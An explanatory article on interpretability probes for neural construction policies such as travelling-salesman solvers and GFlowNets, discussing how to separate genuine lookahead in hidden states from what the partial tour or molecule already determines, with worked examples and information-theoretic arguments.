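# Telling policy lookahead from what a partial object already determines

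## What is a construction policy, and what would count as looking ahead?

A construction policy is a model, usually a neural network, that builds an object by choosing one piece at a time to add. Some plan delivery tours stop by stop, and others assemble candidate drug molecules from fragments. At each step, the network turns its input into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to compute the next choice. To find out what information the hidden states contain, researchers often train a probe, a small model that takes a hidden state as input and predicts a property of interest.

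Suppose a policy has placed 60 stops of a 100-stop tour, and a probe on its hidden state accurately predicts the length of the finished tour. That accuracy alone doesn't show that the network has planned the other 40 stops. Much of the tour's length is already fixed, and the remaining stops will add roughly the same distance under any sensible route. Even before the first choice, a map with widely scattered stops can be expected to need a longer tour than one with tight clusters. The probe could get its whole score from facts like these, even if the hidden state contains nothing about which stops come next.

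### Building a tour one stop at a time

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every point in a given set exactly once. The set of points, with their coordinates, is the problem instance. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, write a tour of instance $s$ as an ordering $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ of its $n$ stops, and the probability that the policy produces this tour as a product of single choices:

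$$p_\theta(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $\pi_{1:t-1}$ denotes the ordered list of stops chosen before step $t$. This list is the partial object, or prefix. The state consists of the prefix and the instance. The total length $L(\pi)$ is a final-object property because it is defined only for a complete ordering.

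The policy never moves a stop once it has placed it, and in its basic form it doesn't search over possible continuations. Its tours are still short. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) reports that its network, building a single tour from a random starting stop, averages 1.07 per cent above the optimum on 100 random stops. Farthest insertion, a hand-written rule, averages 7.59 per cent above it. Results like this are a fair reason to suspect some anticipation inside the network, but they don't establish it, because a rule can pick good next stops without containing any estimate of where the tour will end up.

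(A word to watch: in this literature a "greedy" tour usually means one where the policy takes its own most probable choice at each step. A greedy completion is something else, the object that results when a simple rule, such as "go to the nearest unvisited stop", finishes the prefix without the network.)

A good next choice also depends on less than the full state. *BQ-NCO* (Drakulic, Michel and colleagues, 2023) formalises the relevant part as the tail subproblem, the problem that remains once the prefix is fixed. For the travelling salesman, this means finding the shortest path from the current stop, through all the unvisited stops, back to the origin. Infinitely many combinations of instance and prefix leave the same tail subproblem, and an optimal policy should act identically in all of them. If two vans stand at the same stop with the same 40 stops ahead and the same depot to return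 to, but one has driven 5 kilometres and the other 8, their best continuations are the same, even though the distance already driven is a large part of each route's final length.

### What the routing solvers receive at each step

The network of Kool and colleagues, the Attention Model or AM, has two parts. An encoder takes the coordinates of all stops and passes them through three attention layers, in which each stop's vector absorbs a weighted mix of the others. The output is one embedding per stop, a vector of 128 numbers. The encoder runs once per instance. A much lighter decoder then makes every choice, starting from a context vector that joins three pieces:

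- the mean of all stop embeddings,
- the embedding of the current stop,
- the embedding of the first stop.

A mask excludes the stops already visited. The decoder averages the unvisited stops, using weights that depend on the context vector, to get a second vector called the "glimpse". It scores each unvisited stop against the glimpse and turns the scores into probabilities. Kool and colleagues justify leaving out the other visited stops on the same grounds as the tail subproblem, that their order and coordinates are "irrelevant" to what remains.

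POMO keeps this architecture but uses six encoder layers instead of three. It also changes the training, assigning each stop in turn as the starting point of a tour and comparing each tour's length with the average over all the tours.

This design limits what a probe can recover from a half-built tour. AM and POMO compute the stop embeddings once, before the first choice, so a probe on those embeddings midway through a tour can recover information about the map but not about progress along the tour. The context vector changes from step to step, but it doesn't include the mask. Two prefixes of the same instance that share their first and current stops therefore have identical context vectors, even if one is 10 stops long and the other 90. The glimpse is the first vector that depends on which stops the tour has visited, though not on their order.

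LEHD (Light Encoder and Heavy Decoder), from *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), has only one attention layer in the encoder but six in the decoder. At every step, the decoder recomputes the embeddings of the current stop, the destination (the stop where the tour began) and the unvisited stops. It drops the other visited stops from its input. However, the encoder layer processes all the stops at the start, so an unvisited stop's embedding may still contain information about neighbours the tour has since visited. The network of Drakulic and colleagues is the cleaner case because it starts afresh at each step, using only the coordinates of the remaining problem.

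None of these networks receives the length travelled so far. In AM and POMO it might be partly recoverable, since the mask marks the visited set and one could estimate the distance by assuming a short path through that set. In the network of Drakulic and colleagues, the two vans produce the same input and therefore the same hidden states, so no probe could distinguish 5 kilometres from 8. A probe could still use the number of stops left to estimate a typical length. If every test instance has 100 stops, 40 left means 60 visited, and 60 visited stops have a typical length. A probe for total length can therefore be fairly accurate even when the network has no access to most of what makes up that length.

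The training signals also differ. AM and POMO learn from the length of the whole tour, measured once it is finished. LEHD and the network of Drakulic and colleagues learn to imitate optimal or near-optimal tours one stop at a time, and their loss does not include tour length.

### Policies that sample: GFlowNets

Routing solvers aim at one best object. In drug discovery a chemist would rather have many good candidates that differ from one another, and generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, suit that aim. The paper that introduced them, *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), sets the goal of sampling each finished object $x$ with probability proportional to a positive reward $R(x)$:

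$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}$$

A molecule with reward 0.8 should turn up twice as often as one with reward 0.4. The reward is zero until the object is complete. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for visualising how these networks train, describes a network that takes the current state and outputs a non-negative flow for each possible next action, possibly including one that stops the construction. The policy picks an action with probability proportional to its flow. If the flow into every state equals the flow out of it, the policy produces finished objects with probability proportional to their rewards.

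A well-trained GFlowNet therefore outputs something about the future at every step. In the simplest case, where each partial object can be built in only one way, conservation of flow makes the flow through a partial object equal to the summed rewards of all the finished objects that can grow from it. Training requires this kind of forecast, and whether it counts as lookahead depends on how much of it simpler quantities would also give.

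### Probes and their scores

Probes are built in much the same way everywhere. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AM, POMO and LEHD. Zhang, Cao and colleagues run thousands of instances through a trained network, record the embeddings, label each record, fit the probe on one portion of the data and score it on the rest. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. The probes are linear, so for a numerical label they predict $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state and the probe learns only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

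For numerical properties such as tour length, the usual score is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The denominator is the total squared error from always guessing the average $\bar{y}$. Suppose three finished tours have lengths 7, 8 and 9, and the probe predicts 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The probe's squared errors sum to 0.5, and those from always guessing 8 sum to 2, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$. $R^2$ is 1 when the predictions are perfect, 0 when the probe does only as well as guessing the average, and negative when it does worse.

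For yes-or-no properties, the usual metric is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case receives a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe predicts whether the policy will visit a certain stop within its next five choices. It outputs 0.9 and 0.4 for two prefixes where the policy does, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for three where it doesn't. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

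Both scores depend on the kind of probe as well as on the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with the distance between two stops. The coordinates fix that distance completely, but it is not a linear function of them. A linear probe on AM's initial embeddings, which are a linear transformation of the coordinates, therefore gets an $R^2$ of about zero. When they also give the probe the products of the two stops' embedding entries, $R^2$ rises to 0.71, although the network is unchanged. So a low score can mean that the information is present in a form the probe can't use, and a comparison between two inputs is fair only if the same kind of probe works on both.

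### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that the final property can be predicted from the state is about the problem, and it can be true even if no network exists. For example, a person with a map and the first 60 stops can estimate the length of the finished tour by hand.

The claim that the hidden state predicts the final property is about a representation, but it is still a weak claim. The network computes its hidden state from all or part of the state, so whatever is easy to predict from that input may well remain easy to predict from the hidden state. This can happen even without training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) probed SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that assembles molecules from purchasable starting materials through documented chemical reactions. SynFlowNet's embeddings gave good predictions of many chemical properties. A network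 with the same architecture but random weights gave essentially the same predictions, within 0.005 for drug-likeness, the reward SynFlowNet was trained on.

Lookahead is a stronger claim than either. It means that the hidden state contains information about the policy's own later choices that the same kind of probe cannot get from the baseline features. Baseline features are quantities that can be computed from the state without the network, such as the partial length, the number of pieces left and the value of the greedy completion. Suppose two prefixes agree on all of these features. Both have travelled 5.0 and have 40 stops left, and the nearest-stop rule would finish both in another 3.6. The policy then finishes one in 2.9 and the other in 3.3. A probe limited to the baseline features must give the same answer for both. If a probe on the hidden state can reliably predict which prefix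 will lead to the shorter route, across many such pairs of unseen prefixes, the hidden state contains information about the coming choices that the features leave out.

This stipulated meaning differs from the one in game-playing, where look-ahead search (the phrase Kool and colleagues use for the method behind the Go programs) means trying out moves and examining what follows. A policy could show lookahead in the stipulated sense without simulating anything, if training has given it a good summary of how tours of a certain shape tend to finish.

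The definition also depends on the list of features. Lookahead measured against one list may shrink or disappear when a better feature is added, such as the length of the best completion that a strong conventional solver can find. A probe that finds lookahead shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. Testing whether the policy's next choice depends on that information requires intervening on the hidden state.

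## How much of the finished object is already settled or easy to predict?

Once a policy has placed the first $k$ stops of a tour, the length of the finished tour splits into three terms:

$$L(\pi) = S_k + G_k + \Delta_k$$

The settled part, $S_k$, is the length travelled so far. The remaining part, $C_k = G_k + \Delta_k$, is the length of the policy's completion. $G_k$ is the length of the greedy completion by the nearest-stop rule, including the return to the start. $\Delta_k$ is negative when the policy's completion is shorter than the greedy one.

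The identity holds for every tour because it only adds and subtracts $G_k$. It is useful because anyone with the map and the prefix can compute the first two terms without the network. Two policies that continue from the same prefix share both terms, so only $\Delta_k$ can distinguish the policy from the simple rule.

A small example on a line has all three terms. A tour started at 5 and went straight to 0, so $S_k = 5$. It still has to visit 1, −1.5 and 4, then return to 5. Under the nearest-stop rule, it goes first to 1, which is closer than −1.5, then to −1.5, 4 and back to 5. These moves have lengths 1, 2.5, 5.5 and 1, so $G_k = 10$ and the whole tour has length 15.

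The best completion goes to −1.5 first. The distances are 1.5 to reach −1.5, 2.5 to reach 1, 3 to reach 4 and 1 to return home, so the completion has length 8 and the full tour has length 13. No tour of these stops can be shorter, since a round trip has to cover the 6.5 between −1.5 and 5 twice. For a policy that finds this route, $\Delta_k = 8 - 10 = -2$. A learned policy can find it because it need not always pick the closest stop, as *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out.

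### Why a good policy can forget the distance travelled

Like the two vans with the same tail subproblem, a tour that had gone from 5 out to 6 before coming to 0 would have the same best continuation. It would have travelled 7 instead of 5, but the greedy completion would still cost 10 and the best one 8. In general, if $C(c)$ is the length of a possible completion $c$,

$$\arg\min_c \,[\,S_k + C(c)\,] = \arg\min_c \, C(c)$$

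because $S_k$ is the same for every $c$. A good policy therefore has no need to store the distance travelled.

Some training schemes leave out the steps already taken. Luo and colleagues use the fact that any stretch of an optimal tour is the shortest path between its two ends through the stops in between. They cut stretches of random length and direction out of optimal tours and train the network to rebuild each one from its first stop to its last. The correct answer doesn't depend on how far the tour had gone before the stretch began.

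Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Topological Information as A Powerful Enhancer for Generalizable Neural Method*, start from the same intuition, that visited stops "should no longer influence subsequent decisions". After each choice, their decoder recomputes the average stop embedding over the unvisited stops only, whereas in AM and POMO that average covers every stop and never changes. A probe on their network's context vector could therefore recover some information about which stops are left. As with LEHD, the embeddings may still contain traces of the visited stops.

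A tour builder by Todaka, Yamamoto and Akashi (2026), in *Recycling computational processes of dynamic programming for combinatorial optimization problems*, uses the remaining part explicitly. From the current stop $v$ it moves to the unvisited stop $w$ that minimises

$$d(v, w) + \hat g(w)$$

where $d(v,w)$ is the distance between them and $\hat g(w)$ is an estimate of the shortest path from $w$ through the other unvisited stops and back to the start. The length travelled so far appears nowhere in the rule. On maps of 14 random stops its tours average 1.03 per cent above the optimum.

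The argument requires an objective that is a sum over steps, and it fails if a limit makes the allowed future steps depend on past ones. Say the van on the line may drive at most 16 in total. If it came straight to 0, either completion stays within the limit. If it went by way of 6, the greedy completion would bring its total to 17, so only the better one is allowed. A policy for that problem therefore needs the distance travelled.

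For the ordinary travelling salesman, a probe for total length mixes a quantity the policy may discard with one it needs. This can rank networks backwards. Suppose that, across many test prefixes at the same step, $S_k$ has a variance of 3, $C_k$ has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. One network's hidden states reveal $S_k$ exactly and nothing about $C_k$. Another's reveal $C_k$ exactly and nothing about $S_k$. On total length the first gets an $R^2$ of 0.75 and the second 0.25, although only the second contains anything about the rest of the tour. With the remaining length as the target, the scores are 0 and 1. (In real tours the two parts correlate, because both grow with the spread of the map. The correlation makes the contrast less stark, but the ambiguity remains.)

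The remaining part, $C_k$, is therefore the better target. $\Delta_k$ is the only term that depends on the policy, but it also depends on the simple rule's mistakes. In the line example, a probe can't get −2 from a hidden state that encodes the coming 8 perfectly unless that state also encodes the 10 that the nearest-stop rule would have given, which the network doesn't need to compute. It makes more sense to have the probe predict $C_k$ and to include $G_k$ among the baseline features it is scored against.

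### How far simple features get

The size of $\Delta_k$ depends heavily on the rule. On the 14-stop maps of Todaka and colleagues, nearest-neighbour tours average 14.3 per cent longer than the optimum, while farthest-insertion tours average 1.28 per cent longer. Farthest insertion starts with the two stops farthest apart, then repeatedly inserts the farthest remaining stop where it lengthens the tour least. It does worse on bigger maps. On the 100-stop maps of Kwon and colleagues, POMO's tours were about 6 per cent shorter than those from farthest insertion.

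In the line example, the policy's advantage of 2 depends on the rule we compare it with, and it disappears against farthest insertion. That rule can also complete a prefix if it starts from the direct path from 0 to 5. It inserts −1.5, which adds 3 to the length, then 1 and 4, which add nothing, and reaches the best completion, which has length 8.

The average gap is also a poor guide to what a probe could find. If the nearest-stop route were always exactly 14.3 per cent longer than the policy's, dividing its length by 1.143 would give the policy's length, and the hidden state would add nothing. The probe's usefulness depends on how much the gap varies from case to case and whether simple features explain the variation. Such features may explain some of it. *A Novel Feature-Based Approach to Characterize Algorithm Performance* (2012) uses measurements of the map, such as the area of its convex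 hull and the link lengths in its spanning tree, to characterise how far tours from 2-opt exceed the optimum. (2-opt improves a tour by removing two links and reconnecting the pieces in a shorter way.) So even a probe that predicts $\Delta_k$ is not automatically evidence of lookahead.

Researchers have mostly developed such features for whole maps, but they carry over to a half-built tour if one applies them to the current stop, the unvisited stops and the origin:

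- *The number of stops left and the area they cover.* Together these give a rough length for the rest of the trip.
- *The minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all these points. Every completion connects them too, so no completion can be shorter than the tree. On the line the tree has length 6.5.
- *The convex hull*, the tightest outline around the points. A round trip can't be shorter than the hull's perimeter, so a completion must be at least that perimeter minus the straight distance from the origin to the current stop. On the line the outline collapses to a segment, 13 there and back, and the bound is $13 - 5 = 8$.
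- *Sums of distances from each stop to its nearest neighbours.*
- *The results of several completion rules*, such as nearest stop, farthest insertion and a few runs of 2-opt.

On a line, the hull bound always equals the best completion. This almost never happens on a real map, but the line case shows that an easily computed number can sometimes match what looks like planning.

The simplest predictor of total tour length is a formula that Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved in 1959. If $N$ stops fall uniformly at random over an area $A$, the length of the shortest tour approaches $\beta\sqrt{NA}$ as $N$ grows. *Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Estimating Optimal Solution Values* (Kou, 2025) takes this formula as a starting point. *The random link approximation for the Euclidean traveling salesman problem* (Cerf, Boutet de Monvel and colleagues) estimates $\beta$ at 0.7120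 for a square whose opposite edges are joined to remove border effects. For 400 stops in a unit square, that gives a length of about 14.2 without using the stops' positions.

When every map has the same number of stops and the same area, this formula gives the same answer each time, so predicting how optimal lengths differ requires information about the local arrangement of stops. *The Traveling Salesman and Related Stochastic Problems* corrects its estimates of the average optimal tour length using the sums of distances from each stop to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which correlate strongly with the optimal length. The correction cuts the statistical error by a factor of about three, and therefore the variance by a factor of about nine. This suggests the sums account for nearly 0.9 of the variance in optimal length between random maps of equal size. That share is an inference,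 because the paper estimates an average rather than predicting the length for a single map. If it is roughly right, a probe that predicts tour length from the initial embeddings with an $R^2$ of 0.9 may have recovered little more than how close together the stops are.

Kou adds more features and gets closer. The six are:

- the length of a spanning tree with one extra link, which is a lower bound on the tour,
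- the length of one 2-opt tour, which is an upper bound,
- the mean of many 2-opt tours on a simplified map,
- the standard deviation of the same tours,
- the perimeter of the convex hull,
- $\sqrt{NA}$.

Kou generated 30,000 clustered maps of 20, 50 or 100 stops, fitted models on 24,000 of them and tested on the other 6,000. Linear regression missed the optimal tour length by 2.44 per cent on average, and a small neural network by 1.51 per cent. *The application of machine learning models to optimal TSP tour length estimation*, the journal version by Kou, Golden and Bertazzi, reports the same 1.51 per cent for its best model and 2.02 per cent for the strongest earlier estimator under equivalent conditions. The non-linear models don't seem to rely much on complex interactions between features. When Kou fitted a plain linear regression to the outputs of one of the networks, using the same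 six features, it reproduced them with an $R^2$ of 0.999. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the features themselves, and a linear probe on them would already be a demanding baseline.

One can't convert these percentage errors into $R^2$. In an earlier test on 76 standard maps, Kou found that a line fitted to $\sqrt{NA}$ had an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an average error of 149 per cent. The maps ranged from 52 to 14,051 stops, so a line that was about right for the largest tours and far off for the small ones could still explain nearly all the variance. Probing studies can have the same problem. If one pools prefixes with 90 stops left and prefixes with 10 left, a probe can get an excellent $R^2$ for remaining length from the number of stops left alone, which is a reason to score each step separately.

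The tour builder of Todaka and colleagues uses the most surprising predictor, a linear regression that estimates the length of the *shortest* tour from a table of the *longest* paths on the map. The table has one entry for each combination of a subset of stops and a last stop. On maps of 10 stops, the predictions are off by 1.61 per cent on average. This works partly because a path between only two stops offers no choice of route, so the entries for the smallest subsets are plain distances. But distances don't fully explain the accuracy, because polynomial features built from them needed about ten times as many terms to do equally well.

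Their method is effectively a linear probe applied to the table instead of a hidden state. The procedure that fills the table doesn't search for short tours, yet a linear readout of the table predicts the length of the shortest tour quite accurately. A good probe score for optimal length is therefore weak evidence that the process that produced the probe's input was searching for short tours.

All these accuracy figures are for whole tours, and none appear to have been published for half-built ones. Todaka and colleagues come closest, since their builder uses an estimate of the remaining path at every step, but they report the quality of the finished tours, not the accuracy of the estimates. The whole-tour figures may not transfer well to partial tours. By step 60 the policy has cleared some areas and left others, so the remaining stops are not randomly scattered, and the rest of the trip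 is a path between two fixed endpoints rather than a loop. A baseline for partial tours would require refitting the features on prefixes that the policy produces.

### Molecules, where less adds up

For tour length, "settled" has an exact meaning. For properties of molecules it varies with the property and with how the policy builds.

Size is easy to analyze when each step attaches a fragment and removes nothing, because the current atom count is then a minimum for the final count. The same three-part split applies, with a simple rule for finishing the molecule in place of the nearest-stop rule. A policy that builds molecules through chemical reactions, as SynFlowNet does, needs more care because many reactions lose a few atoms as water or salt.

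The presence of a chemical group is a yes-or-no property. Once the group is there, and if nothing can remove it, the answer is settled at yes. Before that it is open. Suppose that of 100 half-built molecules, 30 already contain the group, 10 will gain it later and 60 never will. A baseline that only checks whether the group is there now gives the 30 a higher score than every negative case. The other 10 positives tie with the negatives, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$ with no forecasting at all. The remedy is to test only on molecules that don't yet have the group, where this baseline falls to 0.5. (Reactions complicate this case as well. An amine that reacts with an acid becomes part of an amide, so a group that was present midway can be missing at the end.)

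Drug-likeness is harder to predict from a partial molecule, because later steps can reverse it. Drug-likeness scores combine several properties, such as weight and solubility in fat, each with a preferred range. One fragment can bring a molecule into a range and the next can push it out, so a partial molecule that scores 0.8 may finish at 0.5. At most, the prefix limits how high the final score can be. If the molecule is already too heavy and can only get heavier, the best score it can still reach keeps falling as it grows.

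For a reversible property, it is safer to keep the final score as the target and include the current score among the baseline features, together with the score of a greedy completion that adds the most helpful fragment until none helps. Subtracting the current score from the final score to get the remaining part, by analogy with tours, is a mistake here because the subtraction can itself create something to predict. Suppose the two scores are independent and have equal variance. A probe that knew only the current score would still predict the difference with an $R^2$ of 0.5, because low scores have more room to rise.

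### A GFlowNet that learns only the rest

GFlowNets offer a case where the training method itself separates what a partial object has already earned from what may follow. An ordinary GFlowNet of the kind that learns a flow for each state has to learn both at once. Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, take them apart. They write the reward as $R(x) = e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is called the energy and a low energy means a high reward, and they assume that one can also compute an energy $\mathcal{E}(s)$ for a partial object $s$. The flow through $s$ then factorises:

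$$F(s) = \sum_{x \ge s} P_B(s \mid x)\, e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)} = e^{-\mathcal{E}(s)} \underbrace{\sum_{x \ge s} P_B(s \mid x)\, e^{-(\mathcal{E}(x) - \mathcal{E}(s))}}_{\tilde F(s)}$$

The sums run over all finished objects $x$ that can grow from $s$. $P_B(s \mid x)$ is the probability of passing through $s$ when taking $x$ apart piece by piece, and it equals 1 if there is only one way to build each object. Taking logarithms turns the split into a sum, $\log F(s) = -\mathcal{E}(s) + \log \tilde F(s)$. The first term is calculated directly, so the network learns only the second, which Pan and colleagues call the forward-looking flow.

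A partial object has earned a reward of 2 so far and can be finished in two ways, one that multiplies the reward by 1.5 and one that multiplies it by 0.5. The finished rewards are 3 and 1, so the flow is 4. A second partial object has earned 6 and has the same two options, which lead to 9 and 3, so its flow is 12. The forward-looking flow is 2 in both cases, and in both the policy should take the first option three times out of four. The reward already earned cancels out of the choice, just as the distance travelled does. If the energy is tour length, the correspondence is exact, with $\mathcal{E}(s)$ becoming $S_k$ and $\tilde F(s)$ becoming a sum of $e^{-C_k}$ over every possible completion.

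Training works on single steps. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, which the policy makes with probability $P_F(s' \mid s)$, the loss pushes the network towards

$$\tilde F(s)\, P_F(s' \mid s) = \tilde F(s')\, P_B(s \mid s')\, e^{-(\mathcal{E}(s') - \mathcal{E}(s))}$$

The change in energy gives each step its own signal, so the network can learn from constructions that stop before the object is complete. Pan and colleagues tested this on a toy task of building a set from elements that each have a fixed energy. A network trained only on incomplete sets did almost as well as one trained on complete sets. They also trained networks to build molecules meant to bind to the protein soluble epoxide hydrolase, using a pretrained model to score both finished and partial molecules. The forward-looking version trained faster than the ordinary ones, and its best 100 molecules scored higher and were more varied.

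These results concern training and don't directly measure hidden states. An ordinary flow-learning GFlowNet has to produce $-\mathcal{E}(s)$ as part of its output, while the forward-looking version has this term computed outside the network. A probe should therefore find the current score of a partial molecule more easily in the ordinary network, even when both networks sample the same molecules. No published study appears to have tested this.

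The forward-looking flow $\tilde F(s)$ also reflects more than the policy's lookahead. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy samples correctly whenever the loss is zero on every step, and the proof works for any energies assigned to partial objects. $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is settled when energies add up, as they do in the set task. For a binding score, it is only the current value, which later fragments can undo, so $\tilde F(s)$ has to include the correction. $\tilde F(s)$ also corresponds to the whole remaining part rather than to $\Delta_k$, and some of that part is easy to predict. For example, a partial molecule with three open attachment points usually has more possible completions than one with a single point, so it tends to have a larger forward-looking flow regardless of which completion the policy prefers.

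## Can the hidden state know more than the partial object shows?

A routing network computes its hidden state from the map and the prefix, using fixed weights. It usually has no other information about the tour it will finish. Searching the hidden state for something "beyond" the partial object is therefore odd, and a standard theorem seems to rule out finding it.

### The data processing argument

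Let $X$ be the state, $\phi(X)$ the hidden state and $Y$ a property of the finished object. Entropy, $H(Y)$, measures the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Shannon's mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is the average drop in that uncertainty when one learns $X$. By the data processing inequality, no computation on $X$ can increase it:

$$I(\phi(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

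The hidden state can contain at most as much information as the partial object. It can also contain less, as in the Attention Model, whose context vector leaves out which stops remain.

If decoding is deterministic, with the policy always taking its most probable choice, then the map and the prefix fix every later choice, and $H(Y \mid X) = 0$. In Shannon's sense, the state already contains all the information about the finished tour, including the exact order of the last 40 stops.

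However, getting that order out of the coordinates takes a lot of computation. In general, a predictor would have to run the remaining 40 steps, as the policy does. Mutual information doesn't account for this computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so the classical measures imply that its large network learned almost nothing.

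"Beyond the prefix" can still sensibly mean beyond a short list of baseline features, such as partial length, stops left and greedy-completion value. These features leave out most of the state, so the inequality allows the hidden state to contain information that they lack. The phrase can also mean that information is easier to extract from the hidden state than from the raw state, which requires a measure that accounts for the predictor's limits.

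### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build those limits into the definition. They start with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear models. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and outputs a probability for every possible value of $Y$. Its log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that occurred, so a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve,

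$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

and usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop from the best loss without any input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose the property is whether the policy will visit a certain stop within its next five choices, which it does for half of all prefixes. Without any input, the best prediction is always a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The best linear probe on the hidden state always assigns a probability of 0.8 to one of the two answers, and that answer is correct for 80 per cent of the prefixes. Its average loss is 0.72 bits, so the hidden state contains 0.28 bits of linearly usable information about that stop.

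If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear models that predict the mean of a Gaussian with a certain fixed variance, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$. A linear probe's $R^2$ is therefore an estimate of usable information, up to a scaling factor.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message encrypted using RSA. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But a realistic classifier can learn the topic from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted one. Decryption therefore increases usable information, even though it is only a computation on the input.

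A network can do the same on a small scale. Suppose two stops lie on a line at positions $a$ and $b$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The distance between them is $|a-b| = 1 - ab$, which is 0 or 2. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ gets an $R^2$ of 0, because neither position correlates with the distance. A linear probe on a hidden unit that computes $ab$ gets an $R^2$ of 1, even though the unit contains less Shannon information than the input, since the product doesn't determine either position.

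Shannon's limit still applies. A network can make information in the state easier to decode, but it can't add information that the state lacks. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) measures what a small neural network can decode from each layer and proves that this amount is a lower bound on the mutual information.

### What should a probe estimate?

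Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe should estimate mutual information. A probe's average log loss cannot be lower than the true conditional entropy, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, however large the probe is, so on this view there is no reason to prefer simple probes.

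They then apply the data processing inequality to BERT, a language network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT.

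The same argument applies to tours. A large enough probe could contain a copy of the policy. Given only the map and the prefix, it could run that copy to the end of the tour. If decoding is deterministic, it could predict the tour's length exactly this way, so a probe on the hidden state couldn't do better.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from this ideal. In eleven languages they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT can't contain less information than fastText, because the word can be recovered from its BERT vector. But the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2 per cent of the total uncertainty. They attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the mappings from finite data. They conclude that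 the field needs a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", though they don't offer one.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but reject mutual information as the goal. They point out that a code assigning every sentence its own integer would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, and would be far less useful. For them, what matters is the work the network has done to make a property accessible. They use $\mathcal{V}$-information for this reason, and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. (Their procedure, conditional probing, measures what the hidden state adds to a baseline.)

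Their view suits the question of lookahead better than mutual information does, because under deterministic decoding the answer from mutual information is known before any experiment and is the same for every policy. But their view leaves the choice of family open, and that choice can determine the result, as it did when Zhang and colleagues probed for the distance between two stops.

One way to make the choice of probe less arbitrary is to look at how the rest of the network processes the hidden state. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* calls information usable if later layers can easily extract it. By that standard, a probe on a routing solver should be about as powerful as the part of the decoder that comes after the hidden state. A much more powerful probe may extract a route length that the policy cannot use.

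The amount of data also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the earlier position by measuring how much information a predictor can extract after seeing a limited number of examples. Processing the input can increase this amount, and adding another input can even reduce it. With unlimited examples, the measure converges to Shannon's mutual information if the predictor's family includes the true distribution, which is the limiting case the 2020 argument describes. If the family doesn't include it, the measure converges to $\mathcal{V}$-information.

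With very little data, Pimentel and Cotterell found that BERT's vectors could give a probe less information than a simple categorical distribution. Likewise, with tours, a probe on 128 hidden numbers may score worse than one on six baseline features because it was trained on too few prefixes. $\mathcal{V}$-information is defined by the best predictor in the family, so a study should add training prefixes until both probes' scores level off.

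### Memory and early random draws

The data processing argument assumes that the network computes the hidden state from the partial object alone. Some construction policies also have a memory or draw random numbers, so their hidden states can contain information that the partial object doesn't.

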